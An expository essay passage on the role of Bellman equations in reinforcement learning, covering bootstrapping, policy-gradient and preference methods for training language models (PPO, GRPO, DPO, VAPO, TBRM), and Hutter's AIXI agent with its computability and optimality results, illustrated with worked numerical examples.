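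Two of the four methods don't use TD learning, so bootstrapping can't explain their failure. Better evidence that bootstrapping is a problem is that results improved substantially when each target included several real rewards before the next estimate. In the example above, ten-step targets would reduce the error at the start from 1 to 0.1. Methods that divide a task into subgoals did better still. Park warns that these techniques shorten the chain of estimates only by a constant factor, so the problem would return in a long enough task.

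Park's other argument, which he calls anecdotal, is that the largest successes of reinforcement learning have used fresh data from the current policy. But fresh data is easier to collect in board games and language tasks than on real robots. Park works on off-policy learning himself and mentions that a robot dog has learned to walk in 20 minutes using it.

Longer targets also have a drawback, because they include the effects of any poor actions in the stored data. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore let the length vary in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*. Their method extends a target through a stored action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives sampled from a policy trained to imitate the data. Otherwise it uses a one-step target. They report better results than earlier methods on long simulated tasks, though the critic used to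 decide when to extend a target may be wrong.

Park's *RL without TD learning* (2025) replaces the usual one-step Bellman recursion with divide and conquer. The learner estimates the value of a long route by combining the values of its two halves, so a route of 1,000 steps needs only about ten rounds of halving. The method still solves smaller problems and reuses the answers, which was the broader idea behind dynamic programming.

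### What would researchers have found without Bellman?

If Bellman hadn't developed dynamic programming, someone else probably would have, since Massé, Wald, Arrow's group and Shapley had each worked out part of it. It is harder to say what learning researchers would have found without the theory.

Reinforcement learning researchers had already found a good deal without using dynamic programming, including Samuel's way of correcting scores and the critic in the 1983 pole-balancer. One can even define the field without it. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, describe reinforcement learning as search combined with long-term memory. Their example is a person who walks around looking for a good phone signal and next time goes straight to the spot that worked.

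Two experiments have used computers to search for learning rules. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021), a search that started from scratch on simple control tasks and small grids rediscovered TD learning. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), a program learned both what to predict and how to use the predictions. The learned rule included a substitute for value functions and a new form of bootstrapping, and it also worked on Atari games, although the program had trained only on toy problems.

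These results suggest that bootstrapping is a natural solution that researchers could find in several ways. They are weaker evidence about history, because people who knew the theory designed both searches. Co-Reyes and his colleagues, for instance, searched only for ways to train an agent that already chose actions by their estimated values.

Watkins developed Q-learning from the problem in Bellman and Dreyfus's book. Someone might have invented the rule by other means, but probably later, and proving that it works would have required something equivalent to Bellman's equation to define the right answers. DQN builds directly on Q-learning. Tesauro could plausibly have built TD-Gammon without the theory of dynamic programming, because it needed only self-play and TD(λ), which grew mainly out of Samuel's work and animal psychology.

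## How much does the training of language models rely on Bellman equations?

Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that modern reinforcement learning methods "depend strongly on the Bellman equation". That is true of Q-learning. For language models, the answer depends on what counts as relying on the equation. Nearly all researchers describe text generation as an MDP. Many now avoid bootstrapping, which uses a critic's estimates for unfinished text in place of the final result. Very few find the best policy by solving the Bellman equation for it, as value iteration does.

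A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers first train it to predict existing text, then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score answers to match their choices. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can supply the reward instead.

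### Text as a decision problem

*VAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, sets out the usual MDP. The state is the prompt and everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is always the current text plus that token. The answer ends when the model writes a special end token, and the reward usually comes only then. The discount factor is usually 1, so a right answer is worth as much after 10,000 tokens as after ten.

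Training a language model doesn't require estimating transition probabilities, which removes one of the two main obstacles to dynamic programming. The other obstacle, the number of states, is worse than usual. Each state contains the whole text so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to it, and dynamic programming has no shared subproblems whose solutions it can reuse. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ possible answers of ten tokens. A critic's value estimates therefore depend on the assumption that similar texts have similar values, which may be false.

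The MDP is also a simplification. Lambert points out that the theory assumes a fixed reward for each state and action, whereas people's preferences drift, even while they label a batch of examples. A model that operates a computer receives only what its commands print, so the text may leave out things that affect what happens next.

### Learning without the equation

In 1992 Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. Let $\tau$ be a complete answer, $r(\tau)$ its reward and $p_\theta(\tau)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces it. The average reward is

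$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, r(\tau)$$

To improve the model, we need the gradient of $J$, which is the direction in which to change the weights to raise $J$ fastest. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Together, these two facts give

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\, r(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Bigr]$$

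The developer samples some answers, scores them, and makes every token in an answer more likely in proportion to the answer's reward. The formula for this update contains no value function and no equation linking one state to the next. If tools or other parts of the environment respond at random, the probabilities of their responses don't appear in the formula either, because they don't depend on the model's weights.

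Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" or "no", "yes" is right, and the model says it a quarter of the time. The model has one weight, the log-odds of "yes". As this weight increases, the log-probability of "yes" rises at a rate of 3/4 and that of "no" falls at a rate of 1/4. A sampled "yes" earns a reward of 1, so it contributes $1 \times 3/4$ to the estimated gradient. A sampled "no" contributes nothing because its reward is 0. The average is $1/4 \times 3/4 = 3/16$, which is the true slope of the expected reward.

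The estimate is right on average but noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise. With a baseline of 1/4, a "yes" contributes $3/4 \times 3/4 = 9/16$ and a "no" contributes $(-1/4) \times (-1/4) = 1/16$. The average is still 3/16, but the variance falls by more than half. The average doesn't change because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so their changes sum to zero.

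Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) write in *Le Critique* that reinforcement learning methods for language models differ mainly in how they reduce this noise. The baseline can use any information that is independent of the token being evaluated, given the text before it. A value function is a good baseline, but not the only one.

### PPO and its critic

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, became the standard method for RLHF. It replaces the reward in REINFORCE with an advantage $\hat A_t$, an estimate of how much better the chosen token was than the model's usual choice at that point. It also limits how far the model can move in response to one batch of answers. Let $\rho_t$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. PPO maximizes the average of

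$$\min\bigl\{\rho_t \hat A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\bigr\}$$

where clipping keeps $\rho_t$ between the two limits. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, the model gains nothing by raising it above 0.12 until it has written new answers.

The advantages come from a critic, typically a copy of the language model that outputs a value instead of token probabilities. At each token, the method calculates the TD error, the gap between the TD learning target and the current estimate. Generalized advantage estimation then adds up the errors from that token onwards, giving later ones less weight:

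$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the method bootstraps. Take an answer of three tokens that earns a reward of 1 at the end, with no discount. The critic's estimates before the three tokens are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The advantages are:

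| Token | Critic's estimate | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the second token gets a penalty because the critic's estimate fell after it. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets credit because the answer turned out to be right. The numbers in the last column are just 1 minus the critic's estimate. In general, when $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, every intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

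$$\hat A_t = \bigl[r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\bigr] + \bigl[r_{t+1} + V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_{t+1})\bigr] + \cdots = R - V(s_t)$$

where $R$ is the final reward. Sutton's prediction errors added up in the same way when $\lambda$ was 1. PPO with these settings is REINFORCE with a learned baseline and a limit on the size of updates. If the critic's own training also uses $\lambda = 1$, its target at every token is the final reward, and no bootstrapping remains anywhere.

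### GRPO

In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's limit on updates but has no critic. The model answers each prompt several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model gives four answers and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong answer gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If all four answers have the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

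Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistake in a right answer gets as much credit as the step that corrected it, a weakness that Michie's matchboxes also had.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, estimates that dropping the critic frees close to half the memory of a training run. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) says that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as quickly becoming the standard for training agents too.

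### Direct preference optimization

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. It learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, without a reward model or any sampling of new answers during training. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to a reference model, normally the one it started from. For the best policy $\pi_*$ under this penalty, the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ must satisfy

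$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. DPO assumes that the chance of someone preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two rewards, so $c(x)$ cancels. Developers can then fit the language model directly to the recorded choices. For example, let $\beta$ be 0.1, and suppose the model has made one answer 20 times as likely as the reference model did and the other 20 times less likely. The difference in reward is $0.1 \times \log 400 \approx 0.6$, so the model implies that people prefer the first answer about 65% of the time. If people prefer it more often than that, training widens the gap.

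No Bellman equation appears in this procedure, but *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) connects the two. Let $V_*$ be the value function of the best policy, including the penalty. The Bellman equation for the text MDP then gives, at each token,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V_*(s_{t+1}) - V_*(s_t)$$

When this is summed over an answer, the intermediate values cancel, as in PPO with $\lambda = 1$, leaving the total reward minus $V_*(x)$. So the unexplained $c(x)$ in DPO is the value of the prompt. The network computes token probabilities from numbers called logits. These act as action values, and in this sense DPO implicitly learns a Q-function.

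This result shows less than it seems to, because the paper also proves that reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one-to-one in the text MDP. The reward is the value of an action minus the value of the state that follows. Any logits, even those of a network with random weights, are therefore optimal for some reward. DPO is useful because it finds a reward that fits people's choices, and it does this by ordinary curve-fitting.

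### Critics for long answers

In 2025, ByteDance's paper *VAPO* argued that methods with properly trained critics could outperform GRPO. It tested a model with 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, averaging over 32 attempts. Ordinary PPO scored 5%. Two methods without critics, DeepSeek's GRPO and a variant called DAPO, had scored 47% and 50% from the same starting model, while VAPO scored 60%.

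Bootstrapping caused much of the trouble with ordinary PPO. With the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ for a token 100 places before the end. For most of a long answer, the critic was therefore learning from its own estimates, which started out badly biased. VAPO first trains the critic on the final rewards of a fixed policy, and keeps using final rewards as the critic's targets afterwards. The score was 11% without the preliminary training, and 33% without final rewards as the targets afterwards.

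VAPO still bootstraps when it calculates the policy's advantages. It raises $\lambda$ for longer answers, but even for a 10,000-token answer, where $\lambda$ is 0.998, the final reward's weight at the first token is only about two billionths. The results therefore suggest that a policy can learn from a critic's estimates if the critic learns from real outcomes. However, the results come from one model and one short exam, and several of VAPO's seven changes to PPO did not involve the critic.

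Critics can still be inaccurate when the reward is many steps away. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested PPO's critic on simulated household tasks and online shopping by comparing its estimates with the average results of sampled continuations. When many steps remained, the critic was close to chance at telling which of two actions was better. *VinePPO* (2024) replaces the learned critic with averages of sampled rewards. It returns to intermediate points in an answer and continues from each one several times, which is possible because a program can restart a text from any point. This requires generating much more text. *FOCUS* (2026) keeps the critic and selectively uses sampled continuations to correct it, and the critic's ranking of states improved steadily during training.

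Venkatraman and colleagues, some of whom work at the French company Mistral AI, give the critic information that the language model can't see, such as the correct answer. In four experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, this critic did better than an ordinary one, and it also beat a group average in the three that included that comparison. The gain was largest on sudoku, where an ordinary critic would almost have to solve the puzzle to judge a partly filled grid. They set $\lambda$ to 1 throughout, so neither the critic nor the policy bootstraps, and they advise against lower values for language models.

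Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, also used a critic to train a much larger model, with 122 billion parameters, at Tencent to carry out tasks on a computer's command line. The model attempts each task only once per round, so there is no group average, and the critic supplies the only baseline. PPO raised the share of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 that the model solved from 49.4% to 64.0%. The discount and $\lambda$ are both 1, so again the critic's intermediate estimates cancel. We can't attribute the whole gain to the critic, because the reward also counted how many of a task's tests the model passed. An earlier attempt that rewarded only complete success had never beaten the starting model.

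### When does a critic pay?

Wei and colleagues made the most direct comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. We would expect this because more attempts reduce noise but don't correct errors in PPO's critic.

On command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 hours of GPU time instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts, the two methods were within 0.6 percentage points of each other, and GRPO needed 18 to 29% less compute. These experiments used a small model and one training run per setting, and PPO's critics had access to the tests. On short mathematics problems, PPO with heavy bootstrapping was among the most compute-efficient options with few attempts, but GRPO overtook it at 1,024 attempts and above.

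In small control tasks, the researchers also removed bootstrapping from PPO while keeping the critic as a baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores stayed within 0.004 of those with light bootstrapping. At least in these tasks, most of the critic's benefit came from its use as a baseline.

### Bellman errors without a critic

Q-learning has had little success with language models. One difficulty, described in *Q-SFT* (2024), is that learning values is very different from predicting the next token, so developers usually have to add new output layers and train them from scratch.

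Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, avoid this by treating the model's logits as its Q-values, as in the argument about DPO. Their method, TBRM, calculates the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation at every token, adds the differences up over the answer, and trains the model to make the square of the total small. The intermediate values cancel once more. Apart from a constant factor, the quantity to minimize is

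$$\Bigl[\,V(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - r(x,y)\Bigr]^2$$

where $V(x)$ comes from the logits for the first token. This is a real attempt to solve the Bellman equation for the best policy. But much of the resulting update raises the probability of the whole answer in proportion to its reward minus $V(x)$ and the penalty, which is close to REINFORCE with a baseline.

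Training a model by matching the two sides of the equation is normally unreliable, because a learner that sees only one next state can't tell its own error from randomness in the outcome. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) credits TBRM's use of whole answers with avoiding this problem. The more important reason is that in text generation, the text so far and the chosen token fully determine the next state, which Yuan and colleagues assume in their derivation. The problem could return for a model whose tools give unpredictable results.

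Yuan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. With four answers per prompt, the larger model averaged about 45.4% with TBRM and 44.1% with GRPO. With one answer per prompt, it averaged 42.9% with TBRM and 41.9% with PPO. TBRM scored lower on some of the tests, including AIME 2024, where PPO scored 25.4% and TBRM 24.1%, although Yuan and colleagues say that it "consistently outperforms" the others. The savings in memory and time were clearer than the gains in accuracy. TBRM with one answer per prompt used a third less memory than PPO, and its training steps were about three times as fast as those of GRPO with four.

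*Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a method closer to classical dynamic programming. It treats a group of attempts at one task as a small decision process and solves the Bellman equation for the policy that produced them. The result of one attempt can then affect the credit given to a step in another. As with Howard's policy iteration, moving towards the better-rated actions provably doesn't make the policy worse, but the proof covers only the small process built from those attempts.

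### What developers disclose

DeepSeek's first report on R1 was fairly specific about how the model was trained. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek trained a preliminary version, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to its V3 base model, with rules that rewarded correct answers in the right format. ByteDance has published DAPO and VAPO, and MiniMax described CISPO in its report on the M1 model. Tencent's T1 uses PPO. All of these are policy gradient methods, some with a critic and some without.

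OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly don't say which algorithms they use to train their main models. OpenAI and Anthropic both described using PPO in 2022, but that is weak evidence of what they use now. If one of them had found a much better use for the Bellman equation, outsiders might not know, just as they didn't know about Howard's work for Sears.

### How much reliance is left?

Researchers nearly always describe text generation as an MDP, but GRPO hardly needs that description. If a model writes one answer without using tools, we can treat the whole answer as a single action. All the tokens share one advantage, and their log-probabilities add up to that of the answer, so the basic gradient is the same as if each token were a separate action. A problem with only one action has no later states for a Bellman equation to connect. The MDP description is more useful for agents that act, see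 the result and act again.

Bootstrapping is optional in the published methods. It has the best chance of becoming important again in long agent tasks, where each attempt takes a lot of compute and a single final reward gives little information about each step. But critics have been least reliable on long tasks, and some recent systems that use critics again don't bootstrap.

Language-model training rarely involves solving the Bellman equation for the best policy, and the clearest example, TBRM, has had convincing results only on small models. DPO's solution satisfies such an equation, but developers can use DPO without knowing that. Lambert's statement therefore fits the history of reinforcement learning better than it fits GRPO, which rests on Williams's gradient. Language-model training still uses the value function, its main inheritance from Bellman's theory, but now mostly to reduce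 noise.

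## What is AIXI, and how is it related to Bellman's equation?

AIXI is an idealized agent that nobody can run, but the Bellman equation plays a larger part in it than in most language-model training. An agent that knows the probability of every outcome can use the equation to choose its actions. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) proposed AIXI as an ideal for an agent that doesn't know these probabilities. AIXI averages over every world that a computer program could produce, giving shorter programs more weight. Hutter's 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also covers agents in known environments before AIXI.

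### The Solomonoff prior

The weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a way to predict a sequence of symbols without knowing the rule behind it. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and choose its program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of 3 bits comes up one time in 8, and one of 5 bits comes up one time in 32. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence $x$ is the probability that the computer's output begins with $x$:

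$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\,=\,x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal computer, $p$ is a program whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. The sum leaves out any program that adds bits to the end of another program in the sum, so the weights total at most 1.

The method predicts the next bit by discarding programs that contradict the sequence so far, then comparing the total weight of those that continue it with 0 to the total weight of those that continue it with 1. Hutter traces this method to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every explanation that fits the facts, and William of Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

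The method learns quickly. Suppose the shortest program for the true sequence has $K$ bits, and the predictor always predicts the bit with more weight. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at 1 or less and can't fall below $2^{-K}$, because the true program always remains. The predictor therefore makes at most $K$ mistakes, however long the sequence. Solomonoff proved a related result for random sequences. If a $K$-bit program can calculate the true probabilities, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most about $0.35K$ over all time, plus a constant.

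### All computable worlds

Hutter extended the prior from sequences to environments. An environment is now a program $q$ that reads the agent's actions and answers each one with an observation and a reward. If the actions so far are $a_1,\ldots,a_n$, the weight of seeing observations $o_1,\ldots,o_n$ and rewards $r_1,\ldots,r_n$ is

$$\xi(o_1r_1\ldots o_nr_n \mid a_1\ldots a_n) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_n)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_nr_n} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

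This is the mixture, written $\xi$ (xi). It includes worlds with random events, because a world with coin tosses is equivalent to a collection of programs, each with a fixed list of results. The agent assumes that some program could produce the world, or at least the probabilities of what happens in it. It doesn't need to assume that the world's rules stay the same or that its latest observation shows everything relevant.

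### Planning to the horizon

AIXI takes the action that gives the highest average reward under this mixture, assuming that it will keep choosing in the same way. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line, for an agent that lives for $m$ steps and has reached step $k$:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

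The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that fit the past and would produce one particular future. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future. At each step from $m$ back to $k$, the agent adds up the weighted rewards over everything that might happen after each action, then picks the best action. "Arg max" gives the best first action, not its value. Computer scientists call this alternation of averages and maxima expectimax. Samuel's checkers program worked backwards in a similar way, but alternated between its own best move and its opponent's.

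The same plan has a recursive form. Let $h$ be the history, which is every action, observation and reward so far. The value of a history is

$$V(h) = \max_a \sum_{o,\,r} \xi(o,r \mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r + V(h\,a\,o\,r)\,\bigr]$$

with $V=0$ once the agent's life is over. Here $\xi(o,r \mid h,a)$ is the weight of the programs that fit the history and respond to $a$ with $o$ and $r$, divided by the weight of all the programs that fit the history. The history $h\,a\,o\,r$ is the old one with this step added.

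### What comes from Bellman

This is the Bellman equation for the best policy, with a history in place of the state and the mixture in place of the known probabilities. A fixed lifetime replaces the discount, though some versions of AIXI have a discount and no final step. Hutter writes out the ordinary Bellman equation and matches it term by term to his own.

Bellman's adaptive control already covered learning from experience, but someone had to supply a list of possible worlds and a probability for each. In AIXI, the list contains every computable world, and the probabilities come from the lengths of the programs that compute them.

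Reusing stored answers made dynamic programming practical, but AIXI has none to reuse because no history occurs twice. In Hutter's words, "Every moment in the universe is unique!" With two actions and two possible results at each step, planning 20 steps ahead means considering $4^{20}$ histories, about 1.1 trillion. For a known process with two states, value iteration can plan 20 steps ahead with 40 updates.

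Using only the latest observation as the state wouldn't help an agent much in a rich world. Hutter had in mind something like a robot with a camera, which exchanges about 65,000 bits with its environment at every step and runs for about four billion steps. That is far too few steps to see every possible image, and the robot would seldom see the same one twice.

### Two programs

A simple example shows how the formula balances learning against reward. Suppose only two programs could describe the world, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to the first world and 0.2 to the second. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5 and reveals nothing about which world the agent is in. A risky action gives a reward of 0 in the first world and 1 in the second.

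With one step to live, the agent should play safe, since the risky action is worth only 0.2 on average. With $m$ steps, a single risky action tells the agent which world it is in. In the second world it will then earn 1 at every step, for a total of $m$. In the first it gets nothing once and 0.5 at each of the other $m-1$ steps. The average is

$$0.2\,m + 0.8 \times 0.5\,(m-1) = 0.6m - 0.4$$

Playing safe throughout earns $0.5m$. The two strategies earn the same over four steps, and with more than four the agent should explore. It should explore immediately, because what it learns is more useful when more steps remain.

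If the second program were longer, exploring would take longer to become worthwhile. In this example, the agent must live for more than $2^d$ steps, where $d$ is the difference between the programs' lengths in bits. A difference of 2 bits gives the four steps above, and a difference of 7 bits would give 128. The result therefore depends on the programming language, because the choice of language can make either world's program the shorter one.

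Ordinary dynamic programming could solve this small problem because its states recur. A state depends only on how many steps remain and whether the risky action has given a reward of 1, given a reward of 0, or not been tried. With all programs in the mixture, two histories will usually be consistent with different sets of programs, and Hutter saw no obvious general rule for grouping histories into states.

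### Why no computer can run it

Planning takes an enormous amount of computation, but it isn't what makes AIXI uncomputable. If an agent knows a program for the probabilities in its world, and the world never stops, a computer can find a policy arbitrarily close to the best one. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *On the Computability of AIXI*.

The trouble comes from the mixture, because adding up the weights requires knowing which programs produce the history so far. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may still print the right answer, or it may run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can determine which.

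Leike and Hutter show that no computer can work out AIXI's actions. If one could, somebody could write an environment that does the same calculation. It would give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment is a program, so it has some weight $w$ in the mixture. AIXI earns nothing there, so in time the average reward it predicts for itself falls below $w$. But the environment fits everything that AIXI has seen, so departing from its policy must be worth at least $w$. AIXI would therefore have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

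Some uncomputable things are worse than others. Something is limit computable if a program can keep printing guesses that converge on the right answer, even though nobody can ever tell how close the latest guess is. Logicians write this level as $\Delta^0_2$, one above the ordinary computable level, $\Delta^0_1$. At $\Delta^0_3$, even producing such guesses takes an oracle, an imaginary device that knows whether any given program will halt, and $\Delta^0_4$ takes a stronger oracle. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent has to be limit computable, or it "would be useless to guide practical research". They prove that the versions of AIXI are no harder than these levels:

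| Version | Exactly best action | Within a small margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 definition, endless life | $\Delta^0_4$ | $\Delta^0_3$ |
| 2005 definition, fixed lifetime | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |
| Recursive definition, endless life | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |

The margin helps because two actions may be equally good. As the guesses improve, the one that looks slightly better may keep changing, so the agent may never settle on a choice. An agent that accepts any action close enough to the best doesn't have to detect ties.

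Bellman's recursive form is easier to approximate than Hutter's 2005 definition, and it also gives a more sensible ideal. The two disagree when the probabilities of what happens next add up to less than 1, which can happen because some programs in the mixture produce output for a while and then stop. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues forever without further reward. The 2005 definition weights each reward by the probability of an endless future that contains it. No endless future contains the reward of 1, so the agent chooses the 0.01. The recursive form counts each reward when it arrives, so the agent chooses the 1.

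The 2005 definition with an endless life is not limit computable on some universal computers, even with the margin. Hutter had described AIXI with a fixed lifetime as limit computable, but these theorems don't settle whether that holds for exactly best actions. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), has the same gap between what is proven possible and impossible. The answer matters little in practice, since Hutter wrote in 2000 that the guesses converge too slowly to be of direct use.

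### AIXItl

Hutter's 2000 paper also describes a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle, now known as AIXItl. It limits each program's computing time per step to $t$ and its length to $l$. If some program within these limits behaves intelligently, then one can run all the programs that meet them at every step and follow the best.

It is hard to tell which program is best, because the true measure, average reward under the mixture, is uncomputable. Hutter requires each program to print an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. A program could be chosen by overestimating its reward, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate. At every step it runs each of these for time $t$ and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

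Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program that fits within its limits and has a short enough proof that its reward estimates are justified. Performance here is measured by the justified estimate, which may be far less than the reward the program would actually earn. A program that chooses excellent actions therefore has no advantage if it lacks a high justified estimate. AIXItl can also switch programs in the middle of a plan, and the new program may have trouble continuing it, just as, Hutter notes, it is hard to take over someone else's game of chess.

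The computing time per step is proportional to $2^l \times t$. A length limit of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, allows roughly $10^{30}$ programs. A computer that ran a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. The search for proofs comes first and takes much longer, because the proofs are longer than the programs. The method shows that a computable agent can have a guarantee of this kind, but in 2012 Hutter still called the method computationally intractable.

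### In what sense is AIXI optimal?

AIXI is constructed so that no agent earns more reward on average under the mixture. In 2000 Hutter made a stronger claim, writing that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster, counted in steps of interaction. He didn't prove this, and he gave two examples that show how hard it is even to state the right theorem.

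In the first example, the agent starts by pressing one of two buttons. One leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 forever, and the other to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. The first button leads to heaven in one world, and the second does in another. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has to press one of them, and either choice leads to hell in one of the worlds. So no agent can come close to the best possible reward in every environment.

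In the second, one of many actions is right and the others earn nothing. If the right action is a 20-bit combination, the agent may need about a million attempts. A predictor could make only about 20 mistakes in a world of that complexity, because it sees the right answer after each one, while the agent has to learn by trial and error.

In 2012, Hutter reported that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This is a weak property. In the toy case, an agent that always plays safe is also Pareto optimal, because any agent that ever tries the risky action earns less in the first world. Hutter also reported that a variant of AIXI eventually earns as much as an agent that knew the environment from the start. As the heaven-and-hell example shows, this can hold only in environments where early mistakes are not permanent. The 2024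 textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, still calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior".

### A measure of intelligence

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn the same idea into a measure of intelligence. They published it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The verbal version is that intelligence is the ability to do well in a wide range of environments. The formula for the intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

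$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $\mu$ is a computable environment whose rewards add up to at most 1, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for it, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the policy earns there on average. In the toy case with five steps, we can divide the rewards by 5 to keep the total within 1. Always playing safe then scores $\tfrac18 \times 0.5 + \tfrac1{32} \times 0.5 \approx 0.078$, and exploring first scores $\tfrac18 \times 0.4 + \tfrac1{32} \times 1 \approx 0.081$.

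AIXI has the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure, but this is not independent evidence that it is intelligent, because it maximizes the same weighted average that the measure uses. The measure is also uncomputable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) says that building a practical test from it is therefore not straightforward.

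*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports defining intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects weighting them by Ockham's razor. This objection is stronger for agents than for predictors. Solomonoff's predictor will correct a bad weighting as data come in, on any computable sequence. But an agent that gives too little weight to its actual environment may never try the action that would correct the weighting, like the agent in the toy case whose life is too short.

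### Opposite idealizations

Bellman assumes that the decision-maker knows every probability, and his method exists to save computation. Hutter's agent, AIXI, has unlimited computation but starts with no knowledge of its particular world. Bellman's equation still gives an answer, often a good one, when the probabilities are slightly wrong, but AIXI can't give any answer on a finite computer unless someone changes the model.

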